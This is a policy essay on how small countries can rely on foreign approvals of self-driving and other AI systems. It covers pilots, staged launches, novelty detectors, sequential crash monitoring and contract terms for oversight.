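Relying on another country's approval works well for brakes and seat belts, because a crash at 50 km/h puts the same forces on a passenger in Auckland as in Osaka. It works less well for driving software. About a third of New Zealand's roads are unsealed, and many rural bridges have one lane and a give-way sign for drivers in one direction. None of the standards New Zealand accepts requires a test on such a bridge.

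Tesla began offering FSD (Supervised) in New Zealand in September 2025, seven months before RDW approved the system. New Zealand law treats the system as driver assistance and the driver as responsible, so the launch didn't require a committee vote or an exemption. New Zealanders therefore got the technology earlier than most Europeans, but without a public assessment like Traficom's, which covered ice and overtaking.

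New Zealand could keep its list for the parts of a car that work the same everywhere and add a short local test for software that steers. The test would cost importers little if they only had to do it once for each major version of the software.

### Used cars set up for somewhere else

Used cars are the least supervised route. The UN Environment Programme counted 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses exported from the EU, Japan and the United States between 2015 and 2018, about 80 percent of them to low- and middle-income countries. Kenya, for example, imports most of its cars used from Japan and bans those older than eight years, so the cars arriving now date from about 2019 or later, when automatic braking and lane-keeping were already common in Japan.

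The importing country usually checks a car's age, emissions and roadworthiness. The driver-assistance features keep their settings for the country where the car was first sold. In a car imported from Japan, the menus and warnings may be in Japanese, the built-in map may cover only Japan, and the software may not recognise local road signs. The car may also be unable to receive updates outside Japan, and the manufacturer may not know whom to contact about a recall.

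People drive on the left in both Kenya and Japan, which avoids the worst mismatch between imported Japanese cars and local roads. Mongolians drive on the right, but a large number of their cars are used ones from Japan. Some newer cars brake automatically if the driver turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. That happens on a right turn in Japan but on a left turn in Mongolia, so the feature may not work when the driver needs it, or may brake at the wrong time.

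Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that a garage has to realign after replacing the glass, and garages in an importing country may not have the equipment to do this. If the camera points one degree to the side, the measured position of an object 50 metres ahead is off by about 87 centimetres, enough to place a parked car in the wrong part of the lane.

Banning these cars would leave many people with older cars that lack airbags or stability control. A cheaper rule would require importers to switch off steering features that don't suit the country and provide a one-page explanation of the remaining ones in a local language. An inspector could check the camera with a printed target in a car park. Automatic braking for a car directly ahead should usually stay on, because it depends little on local rules.

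### Reliance on foreign medical approvals

Health regulators have thought more than most regulators about how to use each other's work. WHO's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices distinguishes reliance from recognition. Under recognition, a country accepts another regulator's decision as its own. Under reliance, it gives significant weight to the other regulator's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it.

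The guidance also tells regulators to confirm that the product is the same one the other regulator assessed. For software, this means checking the version number and settings as well as the name. RDW's warning about American and European Teslas shows that two versions with the same name can differ.

WHO also helps national authorities learn what is in confidential test files. It assesses some medicines and diagnostic tests itself, through a programme called prequalification. If the manufacturer agrees, WHO shares its reports confidentially with a national authority, which aims to decide within 90 days whether to approve the product. The authority can read how the product performed and in which people, without paying for a new study. No comparable service exists for driving software.

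Even a full report doesn't show how medical AI will work in a particular clinic, as the rejected eye photographs in Thailand illustrate. WHO's approach to tuberculosis software is a good model because WHO judges whether this kind of software is useful and leaves each programme to set its own threshold.

Most general chatbots have no medical approval anywhere for a ministry to rely on, because their developers don't sell them as medical devices.

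| Route | Check abroad | Check at home | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EU type approval | One member state's authority | None required | Local roads and weather |
| Recognition under Article 39 | One authority, with exemptions | Each country decides how much | Test results not public |
| New Zealand's list of standards | Depends on the standard | Papers and condition | Driving software |
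| Used imports | Rules of the first market | Age, emissions, roadworthiness | Settings, updates and recalls |
| Medical reliance | Another regulator or WHO | Own decision, often short | Local patients, staff and equipment |

### Arguments for and against reliance

A small country's government may have only two or three vehicle engineers, while RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals for vehicles and components a year. Suppose that repeating the Dutch tests cost $2 million. That would be about $300 per car for Finland's 6,500 Teslas, but $10,000 per car for an island with 200. No company would pay that, so the island would never get the system.

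A country doesn't have to repeat every test done abroad. Its regulator can accept foreign results for the driver-monitoring camera, the protection against hacking and the behaviour of the brakes, which hardly change at the border. It can then spend its money on testing how the vehicle handles things that do change, such as ice, cattle, road signs and local driving habits.

Another argument for reliance is that it is faster. If a system prevents deaths, people die while a regulator repeats work that someone else has done well. But this argument applies only when there is good evidence that the system saves lives. Waymo has published strong evidence for its robotaxis in American cities. The public evidence for Tesla's European system is much weaker, so Finland has less reason to hurry.

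Repeated tests also catch mistakes that a single shared test misses. Germany's vehicle authority approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software cut emissions properly only during official tests, and the rest of the EU had to accept them. American regulators exposed the deception in 2015. The EU has since given the Commission and national authorities more power to test cars already on sale.

Regulators take a similar risk when they depend on the developer's figures. In June, ETSC cited a Reuters report that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. A country that reads only another authority's summary can't easily detect misleading data.

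A country that relies on another's approval can sometimes see the test file, although critics of reliance say it never does. Finland's Traficom went through the documents with Tesla and RDW. But Finland has a vote as an EU member, and a Pacific island with no vote and few customers would have less leverage to get the same file. The island could still make access a condition of approval, and treat a refusal as a sign that it knows too little to rely on the certificate.

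A country with little leverage can still have some influence. Finland has about 1.2 percent of the EU's population and doesn't deserve sole credit for the cut in the speed margin, since Sweden, ETSC and others had also objected and Tesla needed votes from large countries. But because several objectors raised the same issue, Tesla had one clear problem to fix. The cut applies across Europe, so the countries that had already recognised the system should benefit too.

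More broadly, ETSC wants independent investigators to publish their findings after a crash so that regulators elsewhere can learn from them. Otherwise, a country that relied on a foreign approval may never find out that the system has failed on a road much like its own. Any agreement to rely on another regulator should therefore cover information about crashes, recalls and withdrawn approvals, as well as the original certificate.

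### Choosing how far to rely

A country can reasonably accept another's approval outright when the product is the same version and works in much the same way everywhere, or when the two places match on the conditions that matter. If Finland tested a system thoroughly on ice and forest roads, Estonia could reasonably accept the result. A tropical island could accept the same certificate for the driver-monitoring camera, but should give it little weight as evidence that the system can handle floods.

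**A regulator can accept another country's approval with conditions.** The best conditions are those the software can enforce. A car already measures the outside temperature and identifies which road it is on, so a regulator could ask the manufacturer to require hands on the wheel near or below freezing and to switch off overtaking on roads with one lane in each direction. People can also enforce conditions. Tech.eu's *Finland clears Bliq.ai for driverless vehicle operations* (2026) reports that when Finland cleared Bliq to test cars supervised by remote staff, the company planned to start with a safety driver on board and validate its system locally before its first Finnish winter.

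**Regulators should require a short local study** to answer the question the foreign tests left open. For Tesla's system in Finland, that could be whether ordinary owners can regain control on ice. Over a week or two, about 50 owners would drive on a closed, icy track, once with their hands on the wheel and once with them off, while the car made a small steering error without warning. If the extra delay from having hands off the wheel varies between drivers with a standard deviation of half a second, the study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average extra delay of 0.2 seconds.

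**Countries can assess systems jointly with their neighbours.** Each can test the condition it knows best and share the full results. Finland, Sweden and Norway could divide up testing on ice, around moose and in mountain tunnels. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together in 2013, and a regional body in the Caribbean reviews medicines for small states that couldn't each afford to do so. Aviation authorities also pooled their expertise to write SORA, a method for assessing the risks of drone operations. A group is harder for a company to ignore than a single country. But it is also slower, and its members have to agree in advance whether a majority can bind the rest.

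**Refusing** is right if the system needs a change that the developer won't make, or if the developer won't provide its results and no enforceable condition would limit the harm. A country can refuse without causing a diplomatic dispute. Traficom, for example, publishes a list of other EU countries' small-series vehicle approvals that Finland has declined to recognise. A refusal should state which evidence would change the decision, so that the developer, or a neighbouring country with similar roads, can decide whether to collect it.

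## Deciding to launch, restrict or wait, and monitoring afterwards

A regulator who has compared the places, seen the test results and read the foreign certificate will still be unsure whether the system is safer than people. More people will die if the regulator delays a safer system or launches a more dangerous one. A pilot can reduce both risks, provided it is large enough to show whether the system is safer and the regulator can still refuse a wider launch afterwards.

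### What a pilot is worth

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that an automated driving system would halve a country's road deaths and a 30 percent chance that it would double them. If it took over all driving at once, expected deaths would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95 of the present number, a cut of 5 percent. If a pilot first showed which was true, and the regulator launched the system only if it would halve deaths, expected deaths in each year after the pilot would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 of the present number, a cut of 35 percent. In a country with 100 road deaths a year, a one-year pilot would therefore mean 5 more expected deaths than an immediate launch in the first year, and 30 fewer in every later year.

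A small error in the estimated chance that the system is good could also undo the case for launching at once. A full launch raises expected deaths if that chance is below two-thirds, and nobody can reliably tell a 70 percent chance from a 65 percent one.

A full launch would also show which case is true. If the regulator could withdraw the system after a bad year, launching at once would lead to slightly fewer expected deaths than the pilot, with 95 in the first year and 65 in each later year. But in the bad case, 100 more people would die before the withdrawal. By then, many people would have sold their cars and bus companies would have closed routes, so a full launch would be harder to undo than a pilot.

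A real pilot programme gives only incomplete information about how safe a system is. The 20 robotaxis on the invented island drive 1.46 million km a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 3 injury crashes and 0.015 fatal ones. The table is based on the same 70 and 30 percent chances, and on the assumption that the system either halves both injury crashes and deaths or doubles both.

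| What the regulator counts | Launch if the count is | Cut in expected deaths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full launch) | – | 5% |
| Deaths over one year | 0 | 6% |
| Injury crashes over one month | 0 | 13% |
| Injury crashes over three months | 0 | 17% |
| Injury crashes over one year | 3 or fewer | 28% |
| Everything (perfect knowledge) | – | 35% |

Counting deaths for a year is nearly useless, because the fleet would almost certainly have none whether or not the system is good. A year without a death raises the probability that the system is good only from 70 to 70.5 percent. Counting injury crashes for a year captures most of the possible gain, but only if injuries and deaths rise and fall together.

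The argument for a restricted launch comes from applying the two-thirds threshold to each type of road separately. If the chance of a good result is 90 percent on sealed roads in dry weather, launching there cuts expected deaths on those roads by 35 percent. If the chance is 50 percent on gravel roads that flood, launching there raises expected deaths on those roads by 25 percent.

Waiting makes sense when a country will get the evidence even if it doesn't launch, for example from a neighbour with similar roads that is a year into its own trial. If every small country waits for another, none of them will get that evidence, so a government that decides to wait should state what evidence it is waiting for and until what date.

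### The case for launching early, and who bears the risk

The best-known argument against waiting is *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research organisation RAND. It describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that covered 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Launching early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most.

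The model starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, but a regulator in a new place doesn't know whether they are. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also thought that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, so the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Kalra's spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro, though RAND states that this did not influence the work.

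Part of the benefit in the model comes from cars learning as they drive, but a full launch in a small country would add little to that learning. The island's fleet would add 1.46 million km a year to a worldwide record of hundreds of millions, so a delay there would barely slow progress elsewhere. On flooded gravel roads, however, the fleet might collect the only driving data anyone has. RAND's argument therefore supports a careful pilot on such roads more strongly than a general launch.

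In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to judging a launch by total deaths alone. They consider it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to extra danger so that later ones will be safer. A lower total can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If robotaxis on the island saved ten car occupants a year and killed three more pedestrians, deaths would fall by seven, but pedestrians, who may never be able to afford a ride, would be worse off. The regulator should therefore count casualties separately for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

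Koopman and Widen also warn about comparing a new car with an old fleet. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature crashed about 11 percent more often with it on than with it off, but still much less often than drivers of the average American car, which lacked the same crash-avoidance equipment. A fair test includes the same model of car driven by a person.

A separate objection is that people near a test may not have consented to it. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) compares road tests with drug trials, in which people know they are taking part. Elaine Herzberg didn't know that the car approaching her in Arizona in 2018 was an Uber test vehicle. It killed her after its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian and the distracted safety driver didn't brake. Uber had switched off the emergency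 braking that Volvo built into the car. Millar and Heppner want testers to get informed consent, leave existing safeguards in place, and report harm well enough to show when a test should end.

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't practically be asked to consent to every car that passes them. The nearest substitutes for their consent are public notice, clearly marked vehicles, a staffed phone line, and compensation without a long court case. The regulator can also require the car's ordinary emergency braking to stay on.

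*The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022) argues that the most important ethical issue in the field is who decides to remove the safety driver. Its example is a company that has promised a driverless demonstration but has no proper safety case. Such a company has a strong reason to convince itself that the vehicle is safe, so someone who is not under deadline pressure should decide.

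### How operators enter a new city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the company's procedure for launching in a new city. Waymo compares its cars' performance there with a proven baseline, looks for local differences, adjusts the software if necessary, and checks the result in real driving and simulation. It runs the cars without a driver before opening the service to the public.

Waymo took about a year to go from testing in Denver to admitting public riders. It began testing and collecting 3D data on the city's streets in September 2025, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Waymo announced in the July edition of its *From the road* (2026) that it would soon remove the specialists from behind the wheel, with only employees riding at first. It began gradually admitting members of the public in September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now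 In 14* (2026).

London, where people drive on the left, needed more preparation. Waymo's staff drove the cars by hand from December 2025, according to Just Auto. The April edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) adds that the cars also went through closed-course tests, and that the company used tens of thousands of miles of manual driving to train its software in a simulated London. The cars began to drive themselves only after this preparation, with specialists at the wheel.

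Another operator has followed a similar order. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that Lucid cars with Nuro's software drove with supervisors from January 2026 and began driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November, with public rides planned for early 2027.

Singapore is an example of a small country that controls the stages itself. Its Land Transport Authority (LTA) required shuttles to pass a closed-circuit test, then map and learn their routes without passengers, then carry invited residents, and only then open to everyone (*New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol*, 2025). By late February 2026, one operator's shuttles had driven more than 25,000 km and carried about 740 people (LTA, *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides*, 2026). Two routes opened to the public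 in April, while the third stayed at the familiarisation stage.

Those 25,000 km provide little evidence about crash risk. A system with ten times the injury-crash rate of the island's human drivers would still have a 61 percent chance of driving that far without an injury crash. But LTA planned to keep safety operators on board even after the public launch, and it monitors the shuttles in real time, so it didn't need proof that they were safe without an operator.

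### Stages and criteria for the island

The order of these steps is easy to copy, but a regulator also needs to write down, before the first stage starts, which results would allow the next stage to begin. The figures below are illustrative.

| Stage | Who drives | Where and when | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A local person, while the software logs what it would have done | All roads, wet and dry seasons | 50,000 km, with about 600 meetings with livestock, and an explanation for every dangerous plan |
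| Supervised | The software, with a trained driver | Sealed roads first | 300,000 km without a takeover that prevented a crash |
| Limited service | The software alone | Sealed roads with a signal, dry season | 1.46 million km with 3 or fewer injury crashes |
| Expansion | The software alone | One new road type or season at a time | The earlier stages again for whatever is new |

Recording is the safest stage because the software can't move the car. For the same reason, recording can reveal the software's mistakes but not whether it could recover from them. For example, if the software would have braked late for a goat, the human driver has already braked, and the next image shows a car that stopped in time.

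In the supervised stage, the fleet takes about 75 days to drive 300,000 km. If there are no crash-preventing takeovers in that distance, their true rate is probably below one per 100,000 km, by the rule of three. Someone other than the developer should decide which takeovers prevented a crash, perhaps by replaying each one in simulation.

The approval for limited service should expire when the rains begin. Otherwise, the first storm of the season will be an unplanned test of every car. The criteria also need to cover when to restrict service, so that after a bad month on gravel the cars return to supervised driving there while the rest of the service stays open.

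Other systems can follow the same order. A chatbot's recording stage is a silent trial like the one in Rwanda, and a drone can fly over empty land before it flies near a market.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car will eventually meet something that isn't on the list of conditions, however good the list is. Developers can add a novelty detector, software that scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* reviews the main types of detector.

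| Method | Sign of an unfamiliar input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Low probability for the likeliest answer | Networks are often confident about things they have never seen |
| Energy | Low raw scores for every answer | Relies on the same network that may be wrong |
| Distance | Internal features far from those of the training data | A new object can share the texture or shape of a familiar one |
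| Density | Low probability under a statistical model of the training data | Often works poorly on large, detailed data |
| Reconstruction | Large errors when a second network compresses and rebuilds the input | Less accurate for inputs that are only slightly unusual |
| Ensemble | Several networks disagree | Needs several times the computing |

An invented example shows how the first two differ. A network that knows cars, pedestrians and bicycles gives each a raw score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

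probability of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

For a clear image of a car, the scores might be 10, 2 and 1. For an ox cart, which the network has never seen, they might be 3, −5 and −6. The gaps between the scores are the same, so in both cases the network is 99.95 percent sure that it sees a car. The energy score uses the size of the raw scores as well:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all answers)

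This gives an energy of about −10 for the car and −3 for the ox cart. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so a threshold of −5 would flag the cart. However, one comparison in the review found that no method of this kind did best across all datasets and models, and that plain softmax confidence did best overall.

The threshold affects how many false alarms the car gets. Suppose a robotaxi checks one scene a second for five hours a day, or 18,000 scenes, of which 18 are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises about 17 real alarms and 180 false ones. If the car stopped for every alarm, it would itself be a hazard. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the false ones, but at 80 km/h the car would travel another 44 metres before it reacted.

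Developers often quote AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones across all possible thresholds, but a car has to use one threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for software trained by trial and error, found that for one of nine kinds of disturbance, the detector that ranked inputs better also had more false alarms. It concludes that a developer has to choose whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most. A regulator should ask for all three, with false alarms reported per 100 km of ordinary local driving.

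Results on more realistic changes are mixed:

- *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a lidar detector picking out fallen branches and packages on rural roads, where two older methods wrongly flagged tree trunks in a forest. These are selected scenes, but they show why a detector tuned in a city could be unusable on a forest road.
- *Forecasting the Past* (2026) looks for unusual movement by other road users. Its score is the size of the change that a new example would make to a prediction model if the model trained on it. This worked well for odd behaviour in one set of real driving data, but the pattern varied between datasets.
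- *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers a related task, predicting a model's accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled. Across 29 datasets and 1,444 models, current methods coped with some artificial changes, such as deliberately corrupted images, but not with all kinds of complex real ones.

A demonstration with artificially blurred pictures is therefore weak evidence that a detector will flag a herd at dusk. The regulator can ask the developer to test the detector on the recordings from the first stage, which show the island's real cattle, floods and pickups.

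Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some dangers. Two cars meeting at an unmarked junction in Japan would look familiar to software trained in France, but the software would give priority to the car from the right, while in Japan the car from the left has priority. Detection also doesn't help if the car responds wrongly, as when a Waymo car recognised floodwater and drove into it. Many unfamiliar things are harmless, so the usual response should be to slow down and leave more room, with a full stop only when the car can't find a safe path.

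### Counting crashes without fooling yourself

Incident reports are useful only when combined with the distance driven. American companies must report certain crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, knew of no other company that had published both its crashes and its mileage by December 2025. A regulator should require companies to report the kilometres they drive by road type, area, time of day and software version, and should check their crash lists against police, hospital and insurance records.

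Regulators will want to check the figures every month, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, twelve independent tests have a 46 percent chance of at least one. Monthly tests on a growing record overlap, so their combined chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. Repeated testing can also favour the company. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that extending a pilot that narrowly failed gives a system that isn't good enough another chance to pass by luck.

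*Sequential tests* allow repeated looks. A recent type uses e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the robotaxis have no more injury crashes than the island's human drivers, who have 2 per million km. The regulator starts with a score of 1 and bets that the true rate is 4:

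score = 2^(injury crashes) × e^(−2 × million km driven)

Each crash doubles the score, and every 100,000 km driven lowers it by 18 percent. If the robotaxis are at least as safe as human drivers, the chance that the score ever reaches 5 is at most 1 in 5, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. A score of 5 can therefore be the limit for an investigation, and a score of 20 the limit for a halt.

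| Distance driven so far | Investigate at | Halt at |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 235,000 km | 3 injury crashes | 5 |
| Up to 580,000 km | 4 | 6 |
| Up to 920,000 km | 5 | 7 |
| Up to 1.27 million km | 6 | 8 |

A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would typically reach the halt limit in about two months. One twice as dangerous would take nearly three years, because so few crashes provide little information, whatever the method. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, so the regulator can bet on several rates at once. Adding a bet on ten times the human rate would catch the worst systems sooner.

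Whether to use e-values depends on how often the data will be checked. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compared them in simulations with an older method that divides the permitted error among planned looks at the data. With five planned looks, the older method detected a real effect 87 percent of the time and e-values 69 percent. With a look after every pair of patients, the older method fell to 10 percent and e-values rose to 75. A ministry that reviews a chatbot trial five times should probably use the older method, while a transport agency that receives crash reports every week should use e-values.

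Developers can also use Wald's test, a sequential method from the 1940s, to decide when a system has passed. It compares two possible failure rates as the kilometres accumulate. In their review, Betschinske and colleagues warn that both rates must be at least as strict as the required standard. An earlier proposal for driver assistance compared a just acceptable rate with a worse one, which shortened the test but could let substandard systems pass too often. They also find that Wald's test rarely reduces the minimum test distance. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't have to start again after one failure.

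### Halting for a single event

Using crash counts to judge safety only works if crashes happen independently. Koopman and Widen point out that one bad software update or one large power cut can make hundreds of identical cars fail together. If three robotaxis drive into floodwater on the same afternoon, the regulator shouldn't rely on crash counts to decide what to do, because the failures may share a cause.

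The conditions for an immediate halt should therefore include events that suggest a shared fault, even if nobody is hurt. Examples are driving into moving water, failing to stop for a school bus, losing contact with several cars at once, and continuing to drive with a blocked sensor, as the Iowa van did when ice covered its lidar. The halt can be limited to the roads or weather involved.

A death should lead to a pause and an independent investigation, but not automatically to a permanent ban. A rule that one death ends the programme would eventually remove even a system that halves road deaths, because such a system will still kill people. If the investigation finds a cause that could recur, the service should stay off the roads where that could happen until the company has fixed the problem.

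### Checking every update

A new software version can invalidate the pilot's results. Companies cannot repeat the pilot for every version, but they can replay recorded drives through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this is common practice in the industry and can replace new test drives when only the software has changed. If a company has changed or moved a sensor, the old recordings no longer match what the car detects, and it needs new drives.

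The regulator should keep its own library of local recordings, including every serious incident, and withhold part of it from the developer. Each new version is tested on these recordings before release. It then runs on two cars for a week before going to the other 18, so that a bad update can't affect the whole fleet at once. The company must also be able to restore the old version quickly.

Updates also complicate the crash count. Restarting it after every update would mean never reaching a conclusion, but a single running total could hide a recent decline in safety. It is better to keep both a running total and a separate count since the last major change. For a chatbot, the ministry can repeat its 200 local questions after each change, but only if the developer announces changes. The agreement should therefore fix the version and require notice before it changes.

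### What to put in the contract

A small country has the most influence before it signs, and four subjects deserve most of that influence.

**Data.** Every month, the company reports distance travelled, crashes, takeovers, unanswered requests for help and software versions to the regulator. It also keeps the sensor recordings of every incident. The regulator may publish totals and share the details with other regulators. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that the public should have access to the data because tests on public streets put the people there at some risk. Companies can reasonably ask to keep passengers' journeys and trade secrets out of the public data, but not the number of crashes.

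Legal power to halt a service isn't enough if nobody answers the telephone at night. The contract should name a duty officer, set a time limit in minutes, and allow a halt by road, district or weather. When a halt is ordered, cars should drive to a safe place before stopping, and the regulator should rehearse a halt twice a year. A car out of range won't receive the order, so each car could also be required to get new permission every morning before it carries anyone.

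**Local support.** On the island, the company keeps a recovery crew, spare parts and staff who speak the local language. It also trains police and firefighters, and pays for the time public workers spend on its breakdowns. The contract should state how quickly a crew must reach the farthest point on the route.

**The supplier may leave after launch.** Babyl, a digital health service with more than two million registered users in Rwanda, closed in 2023 after its British parent company collapsed. A robotaxi or chatbot that depends on the supplier's servers could stop working the day the supplier closes. The contract can require a year's notice, a copy of the data in a format others can read, and money held by a bank to remove the vehicles and run a replacement service for some months. A right to the source code is little use to an island with no engineers to run it. It is more useful to keep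 an alternative available, such as a few days' extra blood at each hospital that relies on drones, or a bus that still runs twice a day.

If the company refuses some of these terms, the data and the power to halt the service matter most, because the regulator needs them to detect a problem and stop it. Neighbouring countries can strengthen their bargaining position by offering the same standard contract.

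None of these terms covers a chatbot that nurses have downloaded themselves or a used car that someone has imported. In those cases, monitoring has to start with reports of harm. A ministry can add a question to its clinical incident form about whether anyone consulted an AI service, and the police can record whether a driver-assistance feature was on in a serious crash. These records will be incomplete, but a cluster of similar cases would be enough reason to warn users and write to the developer.
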